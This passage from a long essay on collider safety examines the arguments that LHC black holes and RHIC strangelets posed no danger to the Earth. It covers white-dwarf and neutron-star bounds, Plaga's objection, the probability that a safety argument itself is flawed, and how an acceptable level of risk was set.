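Ellis and colleagues expected each of the LHC's two largest detectors to have a billion collisions a second for ten million seconds a year, for a total of about 10¹⁷ over the planned programme. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface area of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10²² such rays have struck it. The figure of a hundred thousand LHC programmes comes from this total. Across the visible universe, natural collisions equal about 3 × 10¹³ LHC programmes every second.

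Speed, which weakened the Moon's evidence about strangelets, is an even bigger problem for black holes. A cosmic ray that makes a 14 TeV black hole in a stationary target gives it at least 10⁸ GeV of energy, so its Lorentz factor is 7,000 or more.

Most of these black holes would start out with an electric charge, because quarks are charged. A charged black hole loses energy in matter as any other charged particle does. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop one of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun one of well over 100 TeV. The long survival of both therefore rules out danger from charged black holes. Magnetic monopoles are an even easier case, because matter slows them about a hundred times more strongly.

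A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity. It would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth, and the Sun would not stop it either. So the simple cosmic-ray argument fails for black holes that are stable and neutral.

The Earth would trap few of the black holes that the LHC might produce. Giddings and Mangano put the chance of trapping a 4 TeV black hole at between 6 and 14 in 10,000, depending on the number of dimensions, and a 10 TeV one at between 2 and 7 in 100,000. They expected fewer than one trapped black hole over the LHC's lifetime if the mass was above about 7 TeV, but lighter ones could have accumulated.

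### What would have to go wrong

The LHC could produce a dangerous black hole only if several unlikely things were all true. Gravity would have to become strong at no more than a few TeV, an idea most physicists find attractive but rather improbable. Hawking's result that black holes evaporate would have to be wrong, as would the general argument that nothing protects a black hole from decay. The black hole would also have to lose its electric charge while remaining unable to evaporate.

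This last requirement is strange because the process that should neutralise a small charged black hole depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. In this process, called the Schwinger mechanism, the black hole's electric field creates pairs of particles and pulls in those of opposite charge. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which either the Schwinger mechanism or Hawking radiation happens without the other. But they found that the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the black hole's horizon, the surface from which nothing returns, whereas Hawking radiation involves both sides of it. An unknown error in our understanding of horizons could therefore perhaps affect only the radiation.

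Ellis and colleagues add that even a black hole that began neutral would soon become positively charged, because it would absorb heavy protons more readily than light electrons. Giddings and Mangano set these objections aside for the rest of their paper and assumed that stable, neutral black holes exist.

### Growth inside the Earth

A trapped black hole is at first far smaller than a nucleus, but its pull extends beyond its surface. The forces in a solid hold each nucleus in place rather like a spring, and the black hole captures a nucleus if it passes close enough for its pull to overcome those forces. Later its pull reaches further than the width of an atom, and matter flows in from all sides.

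Giddings and Mangano chose assumptions that made this growth as fast as possible. In the first stage, they assumed the black hole absorbs every captured nucleus whole and never slows down. In the second, they treated the Earth's interior as a freely flowing fluid.

| Dimensions of spacetime | Shortest time to consume the Earth |
|---|---|
| 5, with a strongly curved extra dimension | About 300,000 years |
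| 6 | Tens of thousands of years |
| 7 | 6 to 94 billion years, for a Planck scale of 1 to 5 TeV |
| 8 to 11 | Around 100 billion years or more |

A larger number of extra dimensions makes the Earth safer because each one must be smaller to give gravity its observed strength at long range. For a Planck scale of 1 TeV, two extra dimensions would each be about half a millimetre in size, three would be a few nanometres, and four would be smaller than an atom. With four or more, the black hole outgrows the region of strong gravity while it is still tiny, and the rest of its growth depends on ordinary, weaker gravity.

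A rough calculation shows how slow that is. Under ordinary gravity, a black hole of mass M draws in matter from within a distance of about GM ÷ 2v², where v is the speed of sound in the surrounding material. In the Earth's core v is about 10 kilometres per second. For the distance to equal the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the black hole must already weigh about 3 × 10⁸ kilograms. The core's density is about 12,000 kilograms per cubic metre, so the inflow is

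4π × 12,000 × 10⁴ × (10⁻¹⁰)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ kilograms per second

or half a gram a year. The inflow rises with the square of the mass, which halves the time the black hole would need to double at a constant rate. It still comes to about 300 billion years, and the Sun will burn out in about five billion.

So the growth argument is enough by itself for seven or more dimensions. For five or six, it allows growth times that are long by human standards but short compared with a planet's lifetime, so Giddings and Mangano did not rely on it alone.

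### White dwarfs as targets

The safety argument required a body dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with roughly the Sun's mass in a volume like the Earth's. A black hole crossing the middle of a white dwarf would pass through about a million times as much matter as one crossing the middle of the Earth.

The table compares how much matter Giddings and Mangano calculate it would take to stop a black hole with how much the black hole would pass through in a white dwarf. Both amounts are in units of 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre along the black hole's path.

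| Dimensions | Needed to stop 7 TeV | Needed to stop 14 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 40.0 |
| *Available in a white dwarf of 1, 1.1 or 1.2 solar masses* | *13, 21 or 38* | *13, 21 or 38* |

A white dwarf of one solar mass is therefore enough for five or six dimensions, even at the LHC's full energy. Seven dimensions may require a slightly heavier star.

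Cosmic rays also have to make enough black holes. Protons make them most readily, because a heavy nucleus divides its energy among many particles. Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, that every high-energy cosmic ray is an iron nucleus. Cosmic rays hitting a white dwarf would still produce between 7,000 and 38,000 black holes of 14 TeV every million years. Many would pass too near the star's edge to stop inside it, but more than 5,000 would accumulate in ten million years.

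A cosmic ray approaching a strongly magnetic star radiates away much of its energy before it reaches the surface, so, as *The Black Hole Case* points out, not every white dwarf is evidence that the LHC is safe. Giddings and Mangano looked for heavy white dwarfs with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss and listed eight. One of them, WD 1236-495, has 1.1 solar masses and is at least a billion years old. Another, WD 2159-754, is about 2.5 billion years old. They used a mass of 1.17 solar masses for it, but another measurement gives a lower value.

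In six dimensions, a black hole would consume such a star within about a thousand years. In seven dimensions, the slowest case that needed considering, it would take up to 80 million years. The margin in seven dimensions is thin because four of the eight stars are only 100 to 150 million years old, but in that case the Earth would last for tens of billions of years.

Together, the two arguments cover every possible distance for the crossover to ordinary gravity, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres. If the crossover comes at less than 20 nanometres, a black hole grows too slowly to threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it comes at more than about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs should have disappeared long ago. The longest stage of growth takes about 19,000 times longer in the Earth than in a white dwarf, so a white dwarf that has lasted 100 million years is strong evidence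 that the Earth is safe.

### Neutron stars

Neutron stars are even denser and would stop a black hole in a fraction of a millimetre. The black hole would then destroy the star within about ten million years, even in the slowest case, which assumes eleven dimensions. But neutron stars have magnetic fields of at least a hundred million gauss, which leave an arriving proton with barely more than the LHC's equivalent energy.

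Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering the many neutron stars that orbit close to another star. Cosmic rays that hit the companion could make neutral black holes, which a magnetic field does not affect, and some of these would fly on into the neutron star. Even if only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, the neutron star in a typical old pair should have received around ten black holes of 14 TeV. High-energy neutrinos would raise the number into the thousands or more, but nobody had yet measured their flux, so Giddings and Mangano treated the neutron stars as additional evidence.

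### The 2008 verdict

Ellis and colleagues adopted this reasoning. They concluded that stable, neutral black holes either are inconsistent with the survival of dense stars or would grow too slowly to matter within the life of the solar system. They found no basis for concern about any new particle or form of matter from the LHC.

The LHC Safety Assessment Group's report offered little independent confirmation of Giddings and Mangano's analysis of black holes, since Mangano co-wrote both. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008) provided a more independent check in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* and reached the same conclusion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments in sequence, so that each one matters only if the earlier ones fail.

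The sequence depends on how its authors divided up the possibilities. They considered black holes that evaporate at the normal rate and black holes that never evaporate, but not the cases in between.

### Plaga's objection

Plaga proposed such a case in August 2008. He started from a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes radiate much more weakly than Hawking predicted, but radiate more as they gain mass. Such a black hole might last long enough to start growing and then emit radiation at a dangerous rate.

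In his example, a black hole captured by the Earth grows to about one kilogram in a few milliseconds. It then emits 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 million tonnes of TNT every second. This radiation pushes incoming matter away until the black hole takes in only as much as it emits, and it stays at that size for longer than the Sun will last. The Earth would receive 1,300 times its normal internal heat. Near the surface, the effect would be like a continuous nuclear explosion beside the collider.

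The white dwarf argument would not rule out this possibility, because the same object inside a white dwarf would never consume the star and would add too little to its light for astronomers to notice.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied within weeks that Plaga's figure for the power was too high by a factor of 10²³. Hawking radiation depends on a black hole's size, and Plaga's black hole, at about 10⁻⁷ metres across, should emit about a tenth of a microwatt. They argued that he had used a formula for ordinary four-dimensional black holes, in which a one-kilogram black hole would be vastly smaller and therefore vastly hotter. They added that the white dwarf limits would apply to his scenario anyway.

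Plaga replied in a revised version that he had used the formula only to fix one point on the curve and had taken the rest from Casadio and Harms, whose model does not follow the standard relation between size and power. That accurately describes what he did, but it does not fix the problem with the result. To emit 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, a surface that small would have to be hotter than a billion degrees, while Hawking's theory predicts a few thousand. The scenario therefore requires far more Hawking radiation than Hawking predicted, even though it starts by assuming that the radiation is weaker.

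Harms and Casadio also disagreed with Plaga. In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009), written with Fabi, they used their own model to argue against catastrophic growth. The outcome depends on a critical mass at which radiation returns to its normal strength. If this is below about 10,000 kilograms, the black hole decays before it can start growing rapidly, and they considered higher values physically unreasonable. Plaga objected that the critical mass depends on the size of the extra dimension, and he seems to have been right on that narrower point. Any size above about 15 micrometres would put the critical mass over the threshold, and experiments had excluded only sizes above 44 micrometres.

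His other objection was simpler and stronger. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes at least three times heavier than the Planck scale, because their equations are unreliable below that. A collider might make lighter ones, and these might interact less and pass through white dwarfs too. The margin for stopping black holes is limited. In six dimensions, a white dwarf of one solar mass has twenty times the matter needed to stop a 7 TeV black hole, but only twice the matter needed to stop a 14 TeV one. Giddings and Mangano did not address this point in their reply.

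Plaga suggested that CERN raise the LHC's energy in steps of about a factor of two, check the data for signs of long-lived black holes before each increase, and stop at once if any appeared. He did not ask CERN to abandon the collider. Technical problems led CERN to start at 3.5 times the previous record energy instead of the more than five times it had planned.

### What the LHC has found

The LHC's experimenters have looked for microscopic black holes since the machine started running, mainly because finding one would be a spectacular discovery. An evaporating black hole should produce a burst of energetic particles in all directions. The latest search, *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026), examined proton collisions at 13 TeV recorded between 2016 and 2018. It found no sign of black holes and excluded masses below 8.4 to 11.4 TeV,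 depending on the model.

These limits apply to black holes heavy enough for Hawking's theory to work. A black hole near the Planck scale should break up into just a few particles. ATLAS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, has searched separately for these lighter black holes.

The CMS result offers little reassurance to someone who doubts Hawking radiation, because nearly all its models assume that black holes evaporate completely, and only one leaves a stable remnant. A neutral black hole that never evaporated would cross the detector without leaving a track. The LHC's years of running without incident also offer little reassurance, because even the fastest growth in Giddings and Mangano's six-dimensional case takes tens of thousands of years. Those years do count against Plaga's scenario, in which the explosion would follow within milliseconds of capture.

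### A 100 TeV collider

Physicists have proposed a successor that would collide protons at 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) applies the same method to this collider. White dwarfs would stop charged black holes at every relevant energy, so the survival of these stars still rules out charged black holes. For neutral black holes, the paper relies on the survival of neutron stars, which a black hole would consume in less than a day and a half. This argument excludes neutral black holes only if the Planck scale is below 7.3 TeV, but the collider might produce them at Planck scales up to about 14 TeV.

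The gap exists because cosmic rays are rarer at higher energies. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV to match a 100 TeV collision, some fifty times the figure for the LHC. By the approximate law that Giddings and Mangano use, cosmic rays above that energy are about 2,600 times rarer than those above the LHC figure. The safety argument would also no longer hold in their worst case, in which the cosmic rays are iron nuclei. An iron nucleus would need 3 × 10²⁰ eV, well above the energy at which the supply of cosmic rays falls off sharply, so a reviewer would have to show that many of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons.

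At a higher Planck scale, black holes in seven or more dimensions would still grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, because the extra dimensions would be smaller. In six dimensions, Giddings and Mangano's shortest growth time rises with the square of the Planck scale, to roughly three million years at 7.3 TeV and eleven million at 14 TeV. That would leave plenty of time to notice a growing black hole, but nobody has suggested how to remove one from the centre of the Earth.

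## Allowing for mistakes in the safety argument

The bounds on strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes hold only if the reasoning behind them is right. *Probing the Improbable*, a 2010 journal paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines how this condition affects very small probabilities. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. We would expect many of a billion seemingly sound arguments to have hidden flaws, so the chance of a flaw may be much larger than the calculated risk.

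### The formula for argument failure

Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The rules of probability then give

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The upright bar means "given". P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound, and it is the figure that reviewers publish. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the probability that it is unsound. P(X | not A) is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is unsound. Somebody deciding whether to switch on the machine needs P(X), the total probability of catastrophe.

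Suppose reviewers state a risk of 10⁻²⁰, their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the risk is one in a million if it is. Then

P(X) = (10⁻²⁰ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹

The total is a hundred billion times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If the reviewers refined their calculation until it gave 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be 10⁻⁹. It would be the same even if they had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, as Bethe did about igniting the air.

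A figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ did come up in the debate about the LHC. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that Mangano gave it in a 2008 talk at Oxford as an upper limit on the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. The star's survival is strong evidence against the danger, provided that Giddings and Mangano understood the star correctly. The chance that they misunderstood it must be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

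### Faults of theory, model and calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg split soundness into three conditions. The background theory has to be adequate (T), the model that applies it to the case has to be adequate (M), and the calculations have to be correct (C). They ask only for adequacy because a false theory can be good enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics works for many problems but fails for an electron in an atom. The probability of a sound argument is then

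P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The model's chances depend on the theory behind it, whereas someone can do the arithmetic correctly whether or not the theory is any good.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of a gap in theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had concluded eight years earlier that nuclear bombs would not ignite the atmosphere. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

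The builders of the LHC made a similar mistake. In 2007 a magnet from Fermilab, an American particle-physics laboratory, exploded during a test. Johnson quotes Fermilab's director as saying that the designers had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the problem.

Collider safety reviews have had faults of all three kinds. In 1999 physicists ruled out black holes at any collider in the foreseeable future, but in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them under certain assumptions about extra dimensions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite the RHIC reviewers' neglect of the observation selection effect as a fault in the model, which nobody corrected until the collider had run for five years. Thomas's later defence of survival as evidence makes that example less clear-cut. The RHIC review also contained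 at least two calculation errors, in the strength of gravity and the number of natural gold collisions, but neither affected its verdict.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Nobody has measured how often safety arguments fail, so *Probing the Improbable* uses error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. The researchers who counted the retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital studies imply that staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose. From these rates, the paper's three authors judged that 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

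They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely through rounding and copying. (Johnson repeats this as one in ten articles, which is itself a copying error.)

Newer retraction figures do not help much, because fraud accounts for much of the recent rise and many honest mistakes never lead to a retraction. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, put the retraction rate for papers from 2000 to 2024 at 0.12% overall and 0.035% in physics, or about 1 in 2,900. By contrast, critical errors were the most common reason authors had withdrawn papers from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, by September 2024, with 6,018 cases according to *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025).

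Better evidence comes from people who redo the work. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, translated the argument of a widely cited 2006 paper into a language that lets a computer check every step. The 2006 paper gives conditions under which the energy in an extended Higgs theory has a lower limit, and its main theorem turned out to be false. Tooby-Smith had chosen the paper as one of the first in physics to check this way, partly because an error seemed unlikely. The mistake affects only borderline cases and probably did little harm, but it went uncorrected for twenty years.

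*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 research problems that specialists had already solved. Several of the best agent's answers were initially marked wrong, but when the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent had been right in each of these cases. Several errors in 50 solutions is an error rate of at least a few percent, for calculations that typically take an expert about a day. At that rate, a safety review that depends on dozens of such calculations would probably contain at least one mistake.

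Many mistakes do not matter, however. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers. It flagged at least one mistake in 99% of them, but a potentially substantive one in only 24% to 36%, depending on where the papers were published. People who examined a sample of the flagged mistakes confirmed that 83% were real.

The probabilities a reviewer puts into the formula depend on what A means. If A means that the argument contains no mistakes at all, P(not A) is close to 1 for any long paper, but P(X | not A) is tiny because most mistakes are harmless. If A means that the conclusion is justified, P(not A) is much lower and P(X | not A) is higher. A reviewer who combines the error rate for trivial mistakes with the danger from serious ones will overstate the risk. *Probing the Improbable* makes this confusion easy because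 it puts rounding errors alongside retractions. A probability from 1 in 1,000 to a few in 100 looks defensible for a serious failure in a careful physics argument.

### The probability that nobody can measure

P(X | not A) is the hardest input to defend, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg acknowledge. Researchers can estimate how often arguments fail by checking a sample of them. But when a safety argument fails, the reviewer can no longer use it to estimate the risk. The table shows how the total risk depends on both inputs when the stated risk is 10⁻²⁰.

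| Chance that the argument is unsound | Total if the risk is then 10⁻³ | Total if the risk is then 10⁻⁶ | Total if the risk is then 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |

A reviewer who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the right column.

The choice need not be arbitrary, because it depends on what other grounds for safety remain if the argument fails. Suppose A covers only the evidence from white dwarfs. If A fails, a dangerous black hole still requires extra dimensions of the right size and a serious mistake in the theory of evaporation, so P(X | not A) should be low. If A covers the whole safety case, including the theory of evaporation, its failure leaves almost no reason to think P(X | not A) is low. P(X | not A) therefore becomes harder to estimate as a reviewer includes more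 in A.

### What the formula implies for the LHC

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied the formula to the 2008 LHC review. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths (the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill). To stay within that limit, P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be no more than

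1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

They thought it would be very bold to put the chance that the argument was flawed much below 1 in 1,000, but allowed 1 in 10,000 for the sake of discussion. P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for assuming that it was. They concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word". Before anyone relied on it alone, they wanted people from several disciplines to study both probabilities, the acceptable number of deaths and the value of future generations.

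This is a fair criticism of the report, but it does not establish that the risk was too high. Many physicists would consider 0.15% a large overestimate, though they would struggle to prove it. None of the known faults in collider safety reviews has revealed a real route to disaster, but only a handful are known. To get below 0.15% by counting alone, a reviewer would need nearly 700 failed safety arguments with no disaster among them. Such a count would also leave out any failure that ended the world, because nobody would survive to record it. A lower value therefore has to rest on a further argument from physics, which could also be wrong.

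### Does a failed argument mean danger?

Johnson notes that a flawed safety assessment would not make the LHC dangerous, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* makes the same point about RHIC. The formula already allows for this through P(X | not A). But Johnson also writes that the chance of a flawed assessment, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, must mostly determine the ceiling on the LHC's risk. That is true only if we assume nothing about the risk when the assessment is flawed, and so set P(X | not A) to 1. The resulting bound is so loose that no experiment with a named hazard could pass a safety review that relied on it.

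*Probing the Improbable* is open to a similar complaint. Its authors count about 30 steps in the argument from supernovae that Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used for RHIC. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing, which they say would easily overshadow the calculated risk. But that is true only if P(X | not A), the probability of a disaster if the argument is wrong, is above about 7 in a million, since 0.3% of that is 2 × 10⁻⁸, the bound for RHIC's planned run.

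The paper also answers two other objections. One is that its reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so is perfectly safe. The paper replies that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They no longer cancel once somebody has proposed a mechanism, as with strangelets.

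The other objection is that their argument may be unsound. They accept this, but calculate that it makes little difference. Suppose their method would raise a risk estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Even someone who thinks the method is 90% likely to be wrong should raise the estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

### When two arguments share an assumption

A second argument can protect against a mistake in the first. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

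But suppose the two arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and that both fail if it is. The chance that both fail is then slightly over 1 in 10,000. The second argument reduces the chance of failure by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, and a third or fourth argument that uses the same assumption will not reduce it much further.

Kent warned in a footnote that the theoretical arguments and the cosmic-ray bounds for RHIC "are not independent". Getting a bound from observations requires predicting what strangelets would have done to the Moon or the stars. If physicists are wrong about strangelets, both the theoretical arguments and that prediction may fail. Kent added that anyone who claims a very small bound on the risk needs at least as much confidence in every hypothesis behind it.

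The weaknesses listed in Kent's paper on the empirical bounds include an example of a shared assumption. The bounds from the Moon and from supernovae both require an estimate of how easily a moving strangelet breaks up. If strangelets are much more fragile than expected, fewer of those made by cosmic rays survive, and both bounds become weaker. Some strangelets made at RHIC would break up too, but not those that formed almost at rest. The two bounds still protect against different mistakes about where strangelets form and how long they last.

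The LHC's arguments about black holes are closer to independent. The case for evaporation comes from quantum theory, while the white dwarf argument depends on astronomy and on how gravity behaves in extra dimensions. An error about evaporation would leave the evidence from white dwarfs intact. However, the white dwarf argument and the calculation of how black holes would grow inside the Earth use the same description of gravity, so those two are not fully independent.

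### Reducing the chance of a mistake

A reviewer should choose a second line of argument that shares as little as possible with the first. At RHIC, measurements of how often collisions produce light nuclei supported the production estimate without relying on any assumption about the fate of the Moon. The measurements also provided the kind of test that *Probing the Improbable* recommends, which checks whether a method for predicting rare events correctly predicts more common ones.

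Separate teams can look for different mistakes. Kent recommends a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero, as do Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in which one team assesses the risk and another acts as devil's advocate. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expected methods like these to cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude in many cases. That seems optimistic if the teams only read each other's papers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of planted errors. If each reviewer independently caught 30%, it would take about twenty reviewers to cut the chance of missing a given error to 1 in 1,000.

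Neither human nor AI reviewers are independent in practice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared mistakes made it equivalent to only about two independent votes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The designers of Castle Bravo also made an error of omission, so the devil's advocates should spend much of their time looking for what is missing.

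Outsiders can repeat a calculation only if the reviewers publish the full derivation, inputs and any computer code. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had an AI agent redo calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics. The agent raised 88 substantive concerns, though these were not confirmed errors, and it found 85 of them only after running a calculation.

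The published case should also list its assumptions, with the evidence for each one, the arguments that use it, and how the result would change if it were wrong. For the supernova bound, one entry would cover the assumed breakup speed of strangelets. The entry would also list the Moon argument, which needs its own estimate of how easily strangelets break up.

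## Setting the level of risk that is acceptable

However carefully reviewers allow for their own mistakes, they end up with a probability above zero, and somebody has to judge whether it is low enough. The earliest recorded limit is one that Pearl Buck attributed to Arthur Compton in 1959.

### Three in a million

Buck put Compton's limit at "approximately three in one million", in a passage that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints. (Horgan misquotes the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.)

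Kent found no calculation behind the figure. Bethe told him, through the physicist Kurt Gottfried, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck in print. If so, Compton considered an actual risk of about three in a million, not just an upper bound of that size, barely acceptable for the sake of the Allied war effort.

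The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so Compton's limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, which was not outrageous in a war that killed tens of millions. But Compton also told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which implies a limit of zero. The calculated risk also came out just below the limit, which is suspicious. If Bethe was right that Compton invented the number, Compton may have chosen the limit to fit the decision.

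### A "comfortable margin of error"

RHIC's reviewers did not set a limit in advance either. In the first version of their report, dated October 1999, Jaffe and colleagues supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in ten years and asked how many should then have formed on the Moon. The answer was about 10,000 if only iron collisions at RHIC's energy counted, and about 50,000 if collisions of "gold" with iron at the lower AGS energy counted. They wrote that either case "still leaves a comfortable margin of error".

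Since the Moon has survived, these numbers imply that the chance of disaster at RHIC was at most about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000. The table shows the committee's bounds multiplied by a population of 6 billion.

| Natural collisions taken as equivalent | Bound, first version | Expected deaths at that bound | Bound, revised version | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
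| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 120,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁴ | 600,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The first version also described the supernova bound as 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was one expected strangelet over the collider's planned life, so the committee was measuring its safety margin from a 63% chance of making at least one strangelet, and therefore of disaster.

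Kent guessed in 2015 that four able physicists could have made this mistake because the Moon's survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety if the alternative is near-certain disaster at RHIC. In that case, the Moon should have met 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets falls to one, and the Moon's chance of survival rises to e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

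*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* makes much the same mistake when it claims that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the supernova bound permits, the chance of disaster over that time would again be 63%. If the limit were one expected death, the same bound would justify running RHIC for about a month.

### The revised report

Kent criticised the first version of the report, and by July 2000 Jaffe and colleagues had revised it substantially. They removed the remark about a comfortable margin and refused to say what risk would be acceptable. A refined calculation made the bounds from the Moon ten times tighter, but they now acknowledged the loophole in the supernova bound for strangelets that decay in space. They had originally written that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance", but in the revision they relied on theory. They also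 added the production estimate of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for a negatively charged strangelet, having previously calculated a yield only for a positive one, which would have been harmless.

Kent considered the revision adequate as science but was troubled by how Brookhaven handled it. As he understood it, the US government had relied partly on the first version when it authorised RHIC. He knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek approval again or to tell the press that the safety argument had changed, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. This is a serious complaint even if RHIC was safe, because the people who approved the machine had relied on a judgement of acceptable risk that its authors no longer defended.

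Kent had to correct his own paper too. In July 2015, after a query from Eric Johnson, he admitted that he had doubled the committee's weakest bound. He added that the committee's figures could not give a bound better than e⁻¹ times the stated one, and gave the result for the weakest case as 1 in 36,788. That figure is also wrong, since e⁻¹ × 10⁻⁴ is about 1 in 27,000. Neither error affects his argument, but Parson's *The Big One* (2007) may have repeated the first. Its bounds for RHIC include 1 in 50,000 a year, which matches Kent's doubled figure for the first version, and 1 in 500 billion a year, which matches only the revision.

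### Why expected deaths?

The main supernova bound allows a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Kent compares this to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, but across 6 billion people it amounts to 120 expected deaths.

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the bound, called this multiplication "absurd" in *New Scientist*. Kent defends it with two standard principles of risk analysis. The first is that sensible people are averse to risk, so they regard a gamble as no better than its average outcome, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. The second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Together, these principles imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

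Kent then asks how many certain deaths people would have accepted in exchange for running RHIC. He guesses that most would say fewer than about ten, and he is sure that no government would have approved a machine certain to kill 120 people. To call the risk negligible, a reviewer would need a bound far below one expected death, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the committee's favourite Moon-based bound is below that figure, and Kent doubts that even a one-in-eight chance of killing one person is negligible.

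This is a good test because it makes people apply a standard they already use for ordinary accidents. The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound rather than a prediction.

### Radiation rules and future generations

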